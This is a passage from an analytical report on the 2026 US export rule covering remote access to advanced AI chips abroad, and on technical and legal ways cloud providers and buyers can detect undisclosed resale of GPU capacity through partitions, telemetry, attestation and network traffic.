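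The first two examples are fairly close to ordinary resale. A Singapore firm that rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model on them for a client in Beijing gives the client the benefit of the chips without giving it a login. The third example goes much further. A software company may rent chips to run a chatbot and have one large Chinese client among thousands of others. The data centre would need to know about that client, and someone would have to work out how much of the capacity to attribute to it. The same chips usually handle requests from many customers, so there may be no fixed group of machines to count.

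Few data centres now have this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts for long-term capacity may not give operators the right to ask for it, and that operators may have to amend them. Resellers and other customers may then have to change the terms they offer their own customers. If a reseller is reluctant to amend a three-year contract, the operator has little leverage until renewal, unless the contract already requires the reseller to comply with export law.

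Under the rule, the licence requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The customer check is broader and has to cover direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in Macau or an embargoed country. According to National Law Review, the preamble says this is meant to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. A Chinese investor's 20% stake in a Singapore cloud company would therefore be relevant to the check, but would not alone make the company Chinese-headquartered. The operator would still have to trace the company's ownership to find its ultimate parent.

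### What counts as knowledge

A person needs a licence under section 744.24 only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Under the EAR, an official may also infer knowledge from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a seller cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask about the use.

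National Law Review describes Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) as the centre of the rule. Under the note, an exporter that wants to show it had no knowledge must obtain information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the note treats this as "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The exporter must then resolve the red flag before proceeding or apply for a licence.

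For example, a chip seller might ask a Malaysian data centre how it checks its customers and learn that the largest is a reseller whose clients the data centre has never asked about. That answer is probably not sufficient. The seller can request the reseller's client records, obtain other evidence that no covered company will receive more than the threshold, or apply for a licence. If it ships the chips anyway, BIS can presume that it knew of a prohibited use without proving what its staff believed.

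This presumption is useful against resellers because it puts pressure on the data centres that supply them. If a reseller refuses to name its clients, the data centre may be unable to answer its chip supplier's questions and then have difficulty buying more chips. It will therefore probably press the reseller for the names. The data centre has less reason to do this if it already has all the chips it needs, though it must still consider what it knows before it changes how they are used.

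The presumption is much less effective against a reseller that lies. A reseller that supplies a false list of clients appears to be cooperating, and if the list is plausible, neither the data centre nor the exporter may have a red flag to resolve. The broad definition of knowledge helps only when other evidence contradicts the list. For example, an operator that learns from its own engineers that the reseller's main client is a Beijing AI company can no longer rely on a form that names someone else. Note 3 concerns the data centre's checks on its customers, and a data centre with good identity checks can still fail to notice that a customer has sublet its machines.

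### Services that were already running

The rule also applies to existing customers. To continue, a data centre that was already providing a significant volume of computing power to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or face future export restrictions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the data centre must have the licence by then, so an application still pending with BIS would not be enough.

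It is less clear which services qualify for the 90 days. The paragraph on existing services does not define "significant volume", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, who also find its relationship to the main licence requirement unclear. Jones Day read the phrase to mean more than 12 million TPP. On that reading, a cluster like the one in Brisbane, with roughly 2,400 H100s serving a Beijing company, would have needed a licence to continue because it would provide about 38 million TPP.

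This deadline is harder to meet for an operator with an undisclosed reseller. The operator has to find out who is using the chips before it can decide whether it needs a licence, and the reseller has a reason to delay. The operator could end the service, but it might then breach a contract with a customer that turns out to be legitimate.

### Uses and places the rule leaves out

A data centre does not need a licence under the new section to provide capacity for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products, posts or videos on shopping and social media sites. BIS considers them a smaller security risk. Anyone who relies on this exception must report it, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Recommender systems run on many of the same chips as other AI models, so a provider would need a way to confirm that a customer who claims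 the exception is using the capacity for a recommender system.

Capacity at or below 12 million TPP is outside section 744.24 but may still be controlled. According to National Law Review, BIS now interprets an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), as covering a data centre whose main user is a covered company, with a 50% threshold. If a small data centre with 500 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company, that company has access to only 6,332,800 TPP but uses 80% of the chips, so the older provision might still apply. A reseller that hides one large client could therefore create legal risk even for a small operator.

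The largest omission is computing capacity inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and chips in an American data centre have not left the United States. National Law Review concludes that the rule as written does not cover capacity rented from them. It would therefore not have covered the Shanghai start-up that used more than 400 H100 servers in California. At the usual eight chips per server, those machines would provide over 50 million TPP, about four times the threshold that applies abroad.

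### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power to control goods, software and technology, but it is disputed whether this power covers renting out computers. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover such services and reaffirmed this in 2014. The new rule, by the same account, narrows that position substantially without abandoning it.

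WilmerHale considers the rule an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, particularly where it controls what non-American companies do with chips they already have. The firm also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the law to remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

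The argument for BIS is that its rule controls the chips. BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use the goods, and its regulations define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change of end use. In the preamble, BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". This is persuasive for a new shipment, because the chips cross a border and BIS can attach a condition to them. It is less persuasive when an operator gives a new customer a login to chips installed years earlier. A court would have to decide whether that is a change in the use of the goods or the sale of a service.

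BIS also claims that its 2023 rule had already prohibited these rentals, which is harder to reconcile with its own documents. The summary of the 2026 rule refers to "new restrictions", and the agency would have had little need to support a bill prohibiting the rentals if they were already illegal.

Congress could settle the question but had not done so when the rule appeared. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but WilmerHale still described it as proposed legislation on 18 November. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Meanwhile the rule is in force, and an operator that ignores it because a court might strike it down risks losing access to American chips.

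### Screening as a condition of a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used chip licences to impose duties on data centres, though more narrowly. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January, changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips to China. The conditions include limits on quantity, such as a rule that total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

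Another condition requires the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to screen for and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as those that US export rules bar from receiving the chips. A Chinese cloud company could therefore buy chips lawfully and still have to keep a blacklisted Chinese company from renting them.

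Note 3 requires an exporter to obtain information, but the January condition goes further and requires the data centre, as consignee, to prevent access. The published condition has no 12 million TPP threshold, so even a small rental to a prohibited party could breach it. However, its requirement for "rigorous" procedures is vague when customers may sublet capacity. A consignee that checks its direct customers' papers but does not monitor them afterwards might consider its procedures rigorous, yet it would have little chance of discovering an undisclosed end user.

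### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

The customer identification rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have applied to the providers that the 2026 rule leaves out. It defined a provider as any "United States person" that offers infrastructure as a service, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The definition covered providers of both virtual machines and servers reserved for a single client. Each provider would have had to identify its foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious hacking.

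Resellers were one of the main reasons for the proposal because foreign ones generally did not track their customers' identities, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Seeks Comment On Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024). Hackers could also switch servers quickly, which left investigators with little to follow. The proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' compliance as well as their own.

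The proposal would have worked better for authorised resale than for undisclosed resale. It defined a foreign reseller as a foreign person with a formal business relationship with the provider to resell its product, so a customer that quietly passed on its capacity would not have qualified. The provider would have checked that customer's identity like any other's, but would not necessarily have learned who was using the resold capacity. The proposal also covered only services on which customers could run software of their choice, so it probably excluded access to a hosted model.

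The proposed records would have included some useful evidence, covering names, payment details, telephone numbers, and the internet address, date and time of each connection to the account. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, objected to the amount of data and how long providers would have to keep it. To separate foreign customers from domestic ones, providers would also have had to demand proof of status from Americans. CDT argued in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that the reporting duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which often prohibits providers from giving customer information to the government without a subpoena or other legal process.

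BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order, which concerned the training of large models, but the identification requirement goes back to Trump's own 2021 order, so BIS might still be able to finalize that requirement. For now, the proposal imposes no duty on American cloud companies, and the duties in the 2026 rule apply only once chips are abroad.

### Disclosure duties in other countries

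Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These figures would help to check whether imported chips are still in the country and running. An H100 server chip can draw about 700 watts, so 800 at full load would use roughly 560 kilowatts before cooling and other equipment. A data centre that declared 800 chips but used far less power would have to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the chips were idle.

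Import and power records would not identify who rents the chips. A data centre could report its imports and power use accurately while a reseller supplied all of the centre's capacity to a covered company, so the Malaysian government would also need customer records. It has some reason to ask for them, because BIS has said it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule and may respond with import restrictions or stricter licensing. Malaysia already needs a licence for most of the advanced chips it buys.

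## Detecting that a rented machine has been divided

A provider can look for signs of resale in its machines as well as in its customer records. A reseller that rents a server with eight chips will often divide it among several buyers, which changes how the server is configured and how its parts run. Whether the provider can see this depends on how the reseller divides the server and who controls the software. The methods below would miss the resale of a whole server to one buyer.

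### How one machine serves several users

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a chip in hardware. *Concepts*, a chapter of the MIG user guide, explains that the chip's memory comes in eight slices and its processors in seven. A large chip has well over a hundred of these processors, called streaming multiprocessors. Each partition combines memory and processor slices. The smallest has one of each, so a chip can hold up to seven.

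Each partition has its own route through the chip's memory system, including its own cache and memory controllers, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature. A user who saturates the memory of one partition should therefore not slow the others. An administrator can further split a partition into "compute instances", which have separate processors but share the partition's memory.

Under time-sharing, users take turns on the whole set of processors. The system decides whose turn it is (Searles 2021, *GPU Concurrency*). Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) instead lets up to 48 programs run on a chip at once. It protects each program's memory but doesn't contain errors, so a fault in one program can crash others. Nvidia designed MPS for programs that cooperate, though some operators also use it for unrelated ones.

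A virtual GPU is a share of a chip that a hypervisor presents to a virtual machine as if it were a separate device. The hypervisor can base it on a MIG partition or on time-sharing. A time-shared virtual GPU has its own memory but alternates with others in using the processors. For the A100, introduced in 2020, NVIDIA lists a maximum of seven virtual GPUs with MIG and ten with time-sharing. Boards from the current Blackwell generation also support both types, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types*.

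A container can have a whole chip, a MIG partition or time slices on a shared chip. Containers usually share an operating system, so a tenant that needs stronger separation can run its own hypervisor inside a rented virtual machine and create further virtual machines. This nesting normally works only if the provider has made the processor's virtualisation features available to the tenant. A tenant with a bare metal server doesn't need nesting, because it can install its own hypervisor directly on the hardware.

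| Method | What each user has separately | Who can set it up | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG partition | Processors, memory and memory bandwidth | Administrator of the system that controls the chip | A partition layout, with an identifier for each partition |
| Time-shared virtual GPU | Memory | Administrator of the hypervisor | The hypervisor's list of virtual GPUs |
| MPS | Protected memory | Usually the machine's administrator | Several programs active on one chip |
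| Container | Files and running programs | Administrator of the machine or cluster | Container records, storage and network activity |
| Nested virtual machine | A complete operating system | Tenant, if the provider allows nesting | A second hypervisor inside the rented machine |

A tenant often has the rights it needs to create MIG partitions. NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations* explains that turning MIG on or off requires administrator rights, and that an administrator can let ordinary users create and delete partitions. The tenant is the administrator of a bare metal server, and also of a virtual machine with "pass-through", which gives the virtual machine direct control of a physical chip. AWS lists several server types whose chips support MIG, including one with eight Blackwell B200s. A customer that divided all eight as finely as possible would have 56 partitions to use or sell.

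According to NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG*, MIG partitions disappear when the server restarts, unless the administrator has arranged to recreate them. The MIG setting itself survives a restart on an A100, but not on the H100 and later chips. If a provider takes back an H100 server and restarts it before an inspection, the chips will show no sign that a tenant divided them, so the provider has to record the layout while the tenant still has the machine.

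### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues sort the technical data available to providers into four categories. Billing data covers the hardware a customer ordered and the hours of use. Cluster-level data includes power consumption and traffic between servers. Node-level data comes from inside the server and includes how busy the chips' processors and memory are. Workload-level data is the customer's code, training data and settings, which providers normally can't inspect or keep. (A fifth category is the customer information described earlier.)

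The terms of the rental determine how much of this a provider can use to detect division:

| Data | Provider manages the partitions | Provider rents out a virtual machine | Provider hands over the whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Hours for each partition | Hours for each virtual machine | Hours for the server |
| Cluster level | Power of the chip or server, and network traffic | The same | The same |
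| Node level | Use of each partition, with suitable software | Processor, storage and network use; chip use in some cases | Difficult to collect without the tenant's help |
| Partition layout | Known | Known for virtual GPUs, usually unknown with pass-through | Usually unknown |
| Workload level | Normally closed | Normally closed | Normally closed |

A provider that manages the partitions can best see how a machine is divided, because it creates each partition, assigns it to an account and bills for it. For virtual GPUs, NVIDIA requires root (full administrator) rights on the hypervisor's host, which the provider keeps. The tenant of a MIG-backed virtual GPU can still change the compute instances within its partition, so the provider might know the partition's size but miss a further division inside it. The provider will also miss a tenant that leaves its partition intact and gives the login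 to someone else.

Nvidia's standard monitoring tool does not measure the utilisation of individual MIG partitions and shows "N/A" instead. Nvidia recommends a separate data-centre monitoring package that can measure each one. If the standard tool has always reported a customer's utilisation as a percentage and then starts showing "N/A", the customer may have turned on MIG, though a software fault could also interrupt the readings.

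With an ordinary virtual machine, the provider still controls the hypervisor and can measure the machine's use of general-purpose processors, storage and the network. But if the machine uses the AI chip through pass-through, the tenant's software controls the chip, so the hypervisor usually can't read its partition layout. The provider could ask the tenant to run a monitoring program, but a tenant with administrator rights can turn it off. Tenants sometimes have a proper reason to do so, because Nvidia's instructions for enabling MIG include stopping monitoring services that are using the chip. Any customer that starts using MIG would therefore be expected to produce a gap in the readings followed by a new layout.

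On a bare metal server, the provider can observe mostly power, network traffic and billing. Heim and colleagues rate chip utilisation and performance counters (hardware tallies of the operations a chip performs) as difficult to collect in this arrangement. Power readings show roughly how hard the server is working, although power does not rise in proportion to performance. They are little help in detecting whether the server has been divided, because seven small jobs can draw as much power as one large job.

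Traffic between chips is more informative. Heim and colleagues treat it as a sign that the chips are working on the same job, even when the provider can't tell what the job is. Eight chips that never exchange data are therefore probably running separate jobs. But a single company running a chatbot may also load a complete copy of its model onto each chip, and those copies don't need to communicate.

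### Signs of division and their innocent explanations

Companies have good reason to divide chips among their own staff, because a small task can leave most of a chip idle. AWS's *Using GPU partitions in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* recommends partitions to administrators who want to make better use of GPUs across their organisation. A provider that treated every divided chip as evidence of resale would wrongly suspect many customers who were following its own advice.

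A partition layout that changes often could mean that a reseller is fitting chips to new orders, but automatic scheduling could equally be the cause. The driver described in Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* can create and destroy partitions as jobs request them. When its software starts, it also deletes partitions it did not create, so a restart could change a whole server's layout without anyone having decided to change it. If the provider runs the Kubernetes cluster, it can check whether each change followed a job request. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with MIG* describes another component that manages layouts across a cluster, and its records would help with the same check.

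A reseller has to keep its buyers apart, so a resold server may contain several environments with separate administrators, software and storage. An ordinary company may separate its environments just as strictly, for example to keep a test system away from the one its customers use or to isolate a team that handles medical records. The separation is stronger evidence of resale if the environments share no storage, central administrator or anything else. Even then, they might belong to a company that recently bought another firm that still runs its own systems.

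Uneven use is the weakest of these signs. A server that one team uses to train one model should have all eight chips busy at about the same times. If two chips are busy during the day in Europe, three are busy at night and the rest are idle, several groups are probably using the server. Those groups might be a reseller's buyers or the customer's own offices. Partitions for experiments are also used unevenly, since a researcher may leave one idle for hours while reading the results of the last run.

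Repeatedly creating and wiping environments is closer to what a reseller does between buyers, because a new buyer must not find the previous one's files. Software companies also create a clean environment for every automated test and delete it afterward. Length of use may help distinguish the two, since test environments often last minutes and follow changes to the company's code, whereas a buyer might keep one for a day or a month. A wipe that coincides with a change in who logs in is stronger evidence of resale, but logins and traffic are a separate kind of evidence with their own innocent explanations.

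The provider's most useful check is to compare the signs of division with the customer's own account of its work. According to Nvidia's deployment guide, MIG does not support NCCL, the Nvidia software that most large training jobs use to exchange data between chips. Partitions on different chips also can't exchange data directly. If a customer rents 64 chips and says it is training one large model, but the provider finds every chip divided into sevenths, the customer is almost certainly doing something else with the chips at that moment. It may have finished training and begun serving small models, and the provider can ask about that without accusing anyone of resale.

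This restriction also means that partition evidence is poorly suited to the case that most concerns export regulators. An end user who wants to train a large model needs whole chips with fast connections between them. A reseller serving such a customer would rent out complete servers with undivided chips, which would show no signs of partitioning. Those signs are more likely to expose a reseller with many small buyers. Under the November 2026 rule, those buyers could still matter if enough of them were covered companies.

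### How a customer can tell whether it received a whole chip

A buyer also has reason to detect division, because a dishonest reseller can charge for a whole chip and deliver only part of one. The buyer can start with what the chip reports about itself. The standard listing gives the name of the chip or partition, the amount of memory and the number of processors.

The B200 is a convenient example. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* gives the share of memory and processors in each partition, with names such as 3g.90gb for three processor slices and 90 GB of memory. A whole B200 has 148 processors, according to Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, who also measured a peak memory throughput of 6,986 gigabytes a second on a rented one. Its TPP of about 36,000 corresponds to a peak of 36,000 ÷ 16 = 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second.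 Multiplying each figure by the partition's share gives a rough estimate of what a buyer should find:

| Measurement | Whole B200 | 4g.90gb | 3g.90gb | 1g.23gb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of processors | 7/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Share of memory | 8/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| Memory (GB) | 180 | 90 | 90 | 23 |
| Processors | 148 | about 85 | about 63 | about 21 |
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,250 | 1,286 | 964 | 321 |
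| Memory throughput (GB a second) | 6,986 | 3,493 | 3,493 | 873 |

Because memory and processors divide differently, "half a B200" can mean either a 4g.90gb partition or a 3g.90gb partition. The reseller can create one of each, which uses the whole chip. Both buyers would see 90 GB of memory, but the buyer with the 4g.90gb partition would have a third more processors. The reseller could also create two 3g.90gb partitions and leave a seventh of the processors unused.

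The actual counts can be lower than these fractions suggest. A whole A100 has 108 processors, but Nvidia's sample listing gives 98 for its largest partition and 14 for its smallest. A partition labelled 5 GB in the same listing has 4.75 gibibytes available. A buyer therefore learns very little from finding slightly less memory than the label states, but has good reason to complain if a B200 sold as whole has only 90 GB.

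The memory reading is useful only if the buyer also knows the chip model. NVIDIA lists a 139 GB partition for the GB300, which has half the chip's memory but almost as much as a whole H200, at 141 GB. The name and processor count should distinguish the two, but a reseller that controls the hypervisor or the driver may be able to change what the software reports, so a careful buyer will also measure performance.

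A benchmark that multiplies large matrices tests the processors, and one that copies large blocks of data tests the memory. Real programs fall short of a chip's theoretical peak, so the buyer should compare the result with other people's results for the same test on the same model. A 3g.90gb partition should achieve roughly 43% of the normal speed for matrix multiplication and 50% for copying data. Overheating, a power limit or badly installed software can also slow a chip, but none of these would change the processor count.

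Time-sharing is harder to detect. The buyer may see all 148 processors and get full speed whenever the other users are idle. Suppose one other user is busy 30% of the time, and the system splits the chip's time equally during those periods. The buyer's average speed is 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85% of normal, but a short test has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong. Ten short tests at unrelated times would all miss the other user with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A system that reserves fixed turns for idle users is easier to detect because the buyer never gets full speed.

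### Interference from neighbours

A buyer can also look for other users' effects on its own work. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud systems run language models, tenants on shared hardware interfere with one another through memory buses, caches and power, which makes some requests take unpredictably long. The survey lists MIG among the sharing methods affected, while Nvidia says MIG's separate memory paths prevent the problem. The two accounts are partly compatible, because MIG separates the memory paths but the partitions still draw power from one board. Memory interference is therefore probably a better sign of time-sharing or MPS than of a MIG partition.

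Power readings may help reveal that a GPU has been divided with MIG. *Energon* (2025), a paper on information leaks from GPUs, notes that power and temperature readings come from physical sensors and cannot be virtualised, even with MIG. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that, in a test on an A100, an ordinary user confined to a container and the smallest kind of partition could read the power draw of the entire board. Nvidia's sample listing shows an A100 with no memory in use drawing 62 watts of a permitted 400. If a buyer stops all work on a supposedly exclusive A100 and it still draws 300 watts, someone else is probably using it.

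The power test checked whether power readings were accessible on a single machine. Other providers may configure their systems to hide these readings, with good reason, since the same paper uses them to infer private information about other users' work. Missing readings therefore don't indicate that a reseller has something to hide.

Interference can also come from outside the chip. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes how a tenant could detect work on a physically separate GPU in the same server, even without a direct link between the chips, because both used the server's main memory. Unexplained delays therefore don't prove that a reseller has divided the buyer's chip. The buyer may have the whole chip it paid for in a server shared with other customers, which is how many providers sell single chips.

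### A measured test of chip identity

Very few error rates for detecting division have been published. The closest results come from Alpay and Alpay, who tested whether a renter without administrator rights could verify which chip they were using. They rented five GPUs and measured how long each processor within a GPU took to read from different parts of memory. The processors sit at different distances from the memory connections, so the delays form a pattern that can serve as a fingerprint of the chip.

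The fingerprint barely changed during a six-hour run on a fully loaded RTX 5090, a consumer chip. The typical variation for each processor was 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay. Alpay and Alpay then compared that chip with an RTX PRO 6000. They collected 358 sets of measurements, one for each processor on the two chips, and removed differences in overall speed. They assigned each set to the chip of its closest match among the other 357, and every assignment was correct.

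The 100% accuracy is weaker evidence that the method can detect substitution than it seems, because the chips were different products, with 170 and 188 processors, and simply counting the processors would have distinguished them. A dishonest reseller is more likely to swap one chip for another of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test that case and rely on earlier research for the claim that the method would work there.

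They also found differences between generations. On an H200, the delays divided the 132 processors into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side of the memory took 31 cycles longer. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon joined together, and its processors fell into two groups of 74, with an extra delay of 30 cycles. An older V100 showed no such division. A reseller passing off an older chip as a newer one would therefore have to imitate the newer chip's pattern of delays as well as its model name.

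None of the five tests involved a partitioned chip, and Alpay and Alpay did not study interference between tenants. A MIG partition would probably fail their check, because they treat missing processors as a sign of a bad measurement and their test of chip type fills most of the memory. Time-sharing could leave the processor count and the general pattern unchanged. It is unknown how often the test would miss time-sharing or raise a false alarm on a whole chip in a busy server.

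A provider could investigate a reseller by renting capacity from it as an ordinary customer and reading the chip's unique identifier, which Nvidia's standard listing shows alongside an identifier for each partition. If the identifier matched a chip in the provider's inventory, the provider would know which account was supplying the reseller. A match would be stronger evidence of resale than any change in layout, but it would identify only the chip that the reseller assigned. A reseller that controls the software could show a false identifier, but a signed one would be much harder to fake.

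### What confidential computing hides and what attestation can prove

Confidential computing runs a customer's work in a trusted execution environment, an area of the hardware whose contents the provider's software can't read. Heim and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have this feature. It hides code and data that most providers already promise not to inspect, and it may also hide how a tenant has organised the software inside its virtual machine. The provider can still see billing records, power draw and the volume of network traffic.

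Attestation lets a customer verify a protected environment through a report signed by the hardware. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the machine starts, the hardware records digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The customer then sends a random number, and the chip returns a report that contains the number and the fingerprints, signed with its key. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the expected values. The random number shows that the report is new, so a reseller can't reuse an old one.

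A valid attestation report can show that the customer is using a genuine chip in the stated configuration. This is better evidence than a benchmark, but not every renter can obtain it. Alpay and Alpay describe manufacturer attestation as the stronger method where it is available, but they developed their timing test partly because consumer chips and many rented machines do not offer it.

Coverage is also incomplete when a job uses several chips. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), which examines confidential computing on Nvidia's B300, lists what a tenant can verify, including the state of its virtual machine, the chips' own reports and the links visible between them. The tenant cannot verify the software that set up those links, or the tables that control where its traffic can go. A tenant with eight chips therefore has to trust whoever runs this software, though a tenant with one chip doesn't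 depend on it. The B300 system in the paper allocates chips in groups of one, two, four or eight, so a server can have several confidential tenants, each with whole chips.

An ordinary attestation report does not establish where the chip is. Alpay and Alpay estimated their B200's location by timing network signals from known places. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the distance. Measurements from 169 public probes, some hosted by volunteers, placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre the seller had named and ruled out 11 other sites around the world. They discarded one probe because its registered location was evidently wrong. The method can show that a chip is near a probe but not that it is far away, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner.

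The main difficulty for a provider investigating resale is that attestation identifies hardware and software, not the people using them. A chip can produce a valid report while an undisclosed end user is working on it. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use confidential computing to prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest, but they caution that nobody has fully validated these techniques in commercial use. A provider might, for example, require a reseller to run approved software that records every subtenant, and use attestation to confirm that the software is unaltered. The provider would then know that the record was kept as agreed, but would still have to check whether the names in it were real.

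## Detecting unrelated users behind one account

If a divided server has several users, they could all work for the same company. To judge whether they are unrelated, a provider can examine how they log in, when they work and what they run, and check whether anyone is advertising the machines. It can also rent an hour from a suspected intermediary and find out whose chip it receives.

### Logins, traffic and advertisements

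An ordinary company gives login keys to a fairly stable group of people, who use them for months. A reseller needs a key for each buyer, so its account may show many keys that are used for a few hours or days and never again. If the tenant registers its keys through the provider's control panel, the provider can see this pattern directly. If the tenant manages them inside a rented server, the provider sees only each connection's source address, time and amount of data. Some ordinary companies also have many short-lived keys because their software creates one for every automated job, but those connections usually come from the same few machines.

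The number of source addresses is a poor guide to how many people use an account. An engineer who works from an office, a flat and a phone may use three addresses in a day, while a company can send all its employees' traffic through one. Network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share a public address, is common. *ReDAN* (2024) identified 7,605 of 30,154 web clients, about 25%, as behind a NAT device. It had difficulty classifying clients that used a virtual private network (VPN), which relays their traffic through another machine.

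Login times are as ambiguous as uneven use of the chips. If one set of keys is used during working hours in São Paulo, another in Warsaw and a third in Seoul, they could belong to three buyers or to three offices of one company. The offices would probably exchange data and connect to the same company systems, which unrelated buyers would have no reason to do.

A provider can also estimate what kind of work a tenant is doing from telemetry, the measurements that machines report while running. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tries to recognise training even when a tenant disguises it as something else. Training includes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass that produces an answer. Disguising the job doesn't remove the energy used by this extra arithmetic. To detect resale, a provider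 would need finer categories to notice one account training a speech model, rendering a film and simulating proteins in the same week, though a university might also do all three.

A reseller also has to find buyers. If it advertises publicly, the provider can compare the listing with its own inventory. A listing for 64 H200 chips in Johor, available from Monday, would fit a tenant that rents 64 H200s there and has just stopped using them. Many tenants may rent the same popular configuration, so a single match is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the number of chips on offer repeatedly drops on the days when the tenant's idle chips become busy.

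Providers may hold much of this data without examining it for resale. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an interview study of web hosting companies, found that they monitor their systems mainly to keep them running well. Only a minority actively assessed the security of customers' environments, and compromised accounts that caused no disruption often went unnoticed. GPU providers may watch more closely because they have fewer and larger customers, but they have little reason to scrutinize a reseller that pays on time and doesn't overload their systems.

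### Counting machines behind a shared address

Network researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to count the computers behind a shared address. Bellovin (2002), in *A Technique for Counting NATted Hosts*, used the IP ID, a number in the header of each internet packet that helps the recipient reassemble the packet if it gets split on the way. Many operating systems at the time increased this number by one for each packet they sent, so if the packets leaving one address are numbered 100, 5000, 101, 5001 and 102, they probably came from two machines.

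Real sequences have gaps, because some of a machine's packets go to its neighbours and never reach the internet. Bellovin's program therefore added a packet to an existing sequence if its number was within 64 of the last packet's and it arrived within 300 seconds of that packet. The program then joined sequences that seemed to continue one another, discarded any with fewer than 50 packets and counted the rest.

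Bellovin tested the method on real traffic from a research laboratory's wireless network. He divided the network into blocks of 16 addresses, hid the addresses from the program and compared its counts with the true numbers. The program was never off by more than one, and the machines it missed had sent very little traffic. A larger test with 26 machines gave a plausible but inexact result, and a busy file server produced numbers that looked random. Bellovin concluded that the method suited homes and hotels better than most businesses, which run their own servers.

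A tenant's machines in a data centre are more like those businesses, since they may exchange a lot of traffic that never reaches the internet. The method has also become less useful because, according to *A closer look at IP-ID behavior in the Wild*, simple counters are now less popular for security reasons, and the alternatives include random numbers.

Newer methods use flow records, which summarise each connection by its addresses, times and numbers of packets and bytes. Encryption hides the contents of a connection but leaves this information visible. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) explains how to train classifiers on flow records and stresses the need to prevent leakage between training and test data. For example, if one tenant's records appear in both, a classifier may score well by recognising that tenant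 but fail to detect resale by other tenants.

*Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (2023), a thesis about household devices such as cameras and smart speakers, tested what an internet provider could learn from outside a home. It used about nine million flow records from 26 devices behind one NAT. A model based on 28 traffic statistics identified the type of device with 96% average accuracy, and another based on the cloud services each device contacted achieved 92%. All the devices were in a single test network, an easier setting than thousands of different homes.

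The services a machine contacts could also help detect resale. If one virtual machine sends its results to a hospital's storage in Frankfurt and another to a games company's in Seoul, they probably have different users. The provider can identify these destinations without decrypting any traffic, as long as the addresses belong to recognisable organisations.

### What telephone companies learned

Telephone operators have spent years looking for intermediaries that resell calls. In "SIM box" fraud, a carrier diverts international calls over the internet to a device in the destination country that holds many SIM cards and passes the calls on as local ones. The local operator loses the higher fee for an international call. It sees a valid SIM card but not the real caller, much as a chip provider sees a valid account but not the real user. *SigN* (Kouam, Viana and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate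 that operators lost $3.11 billion this way in 2021.

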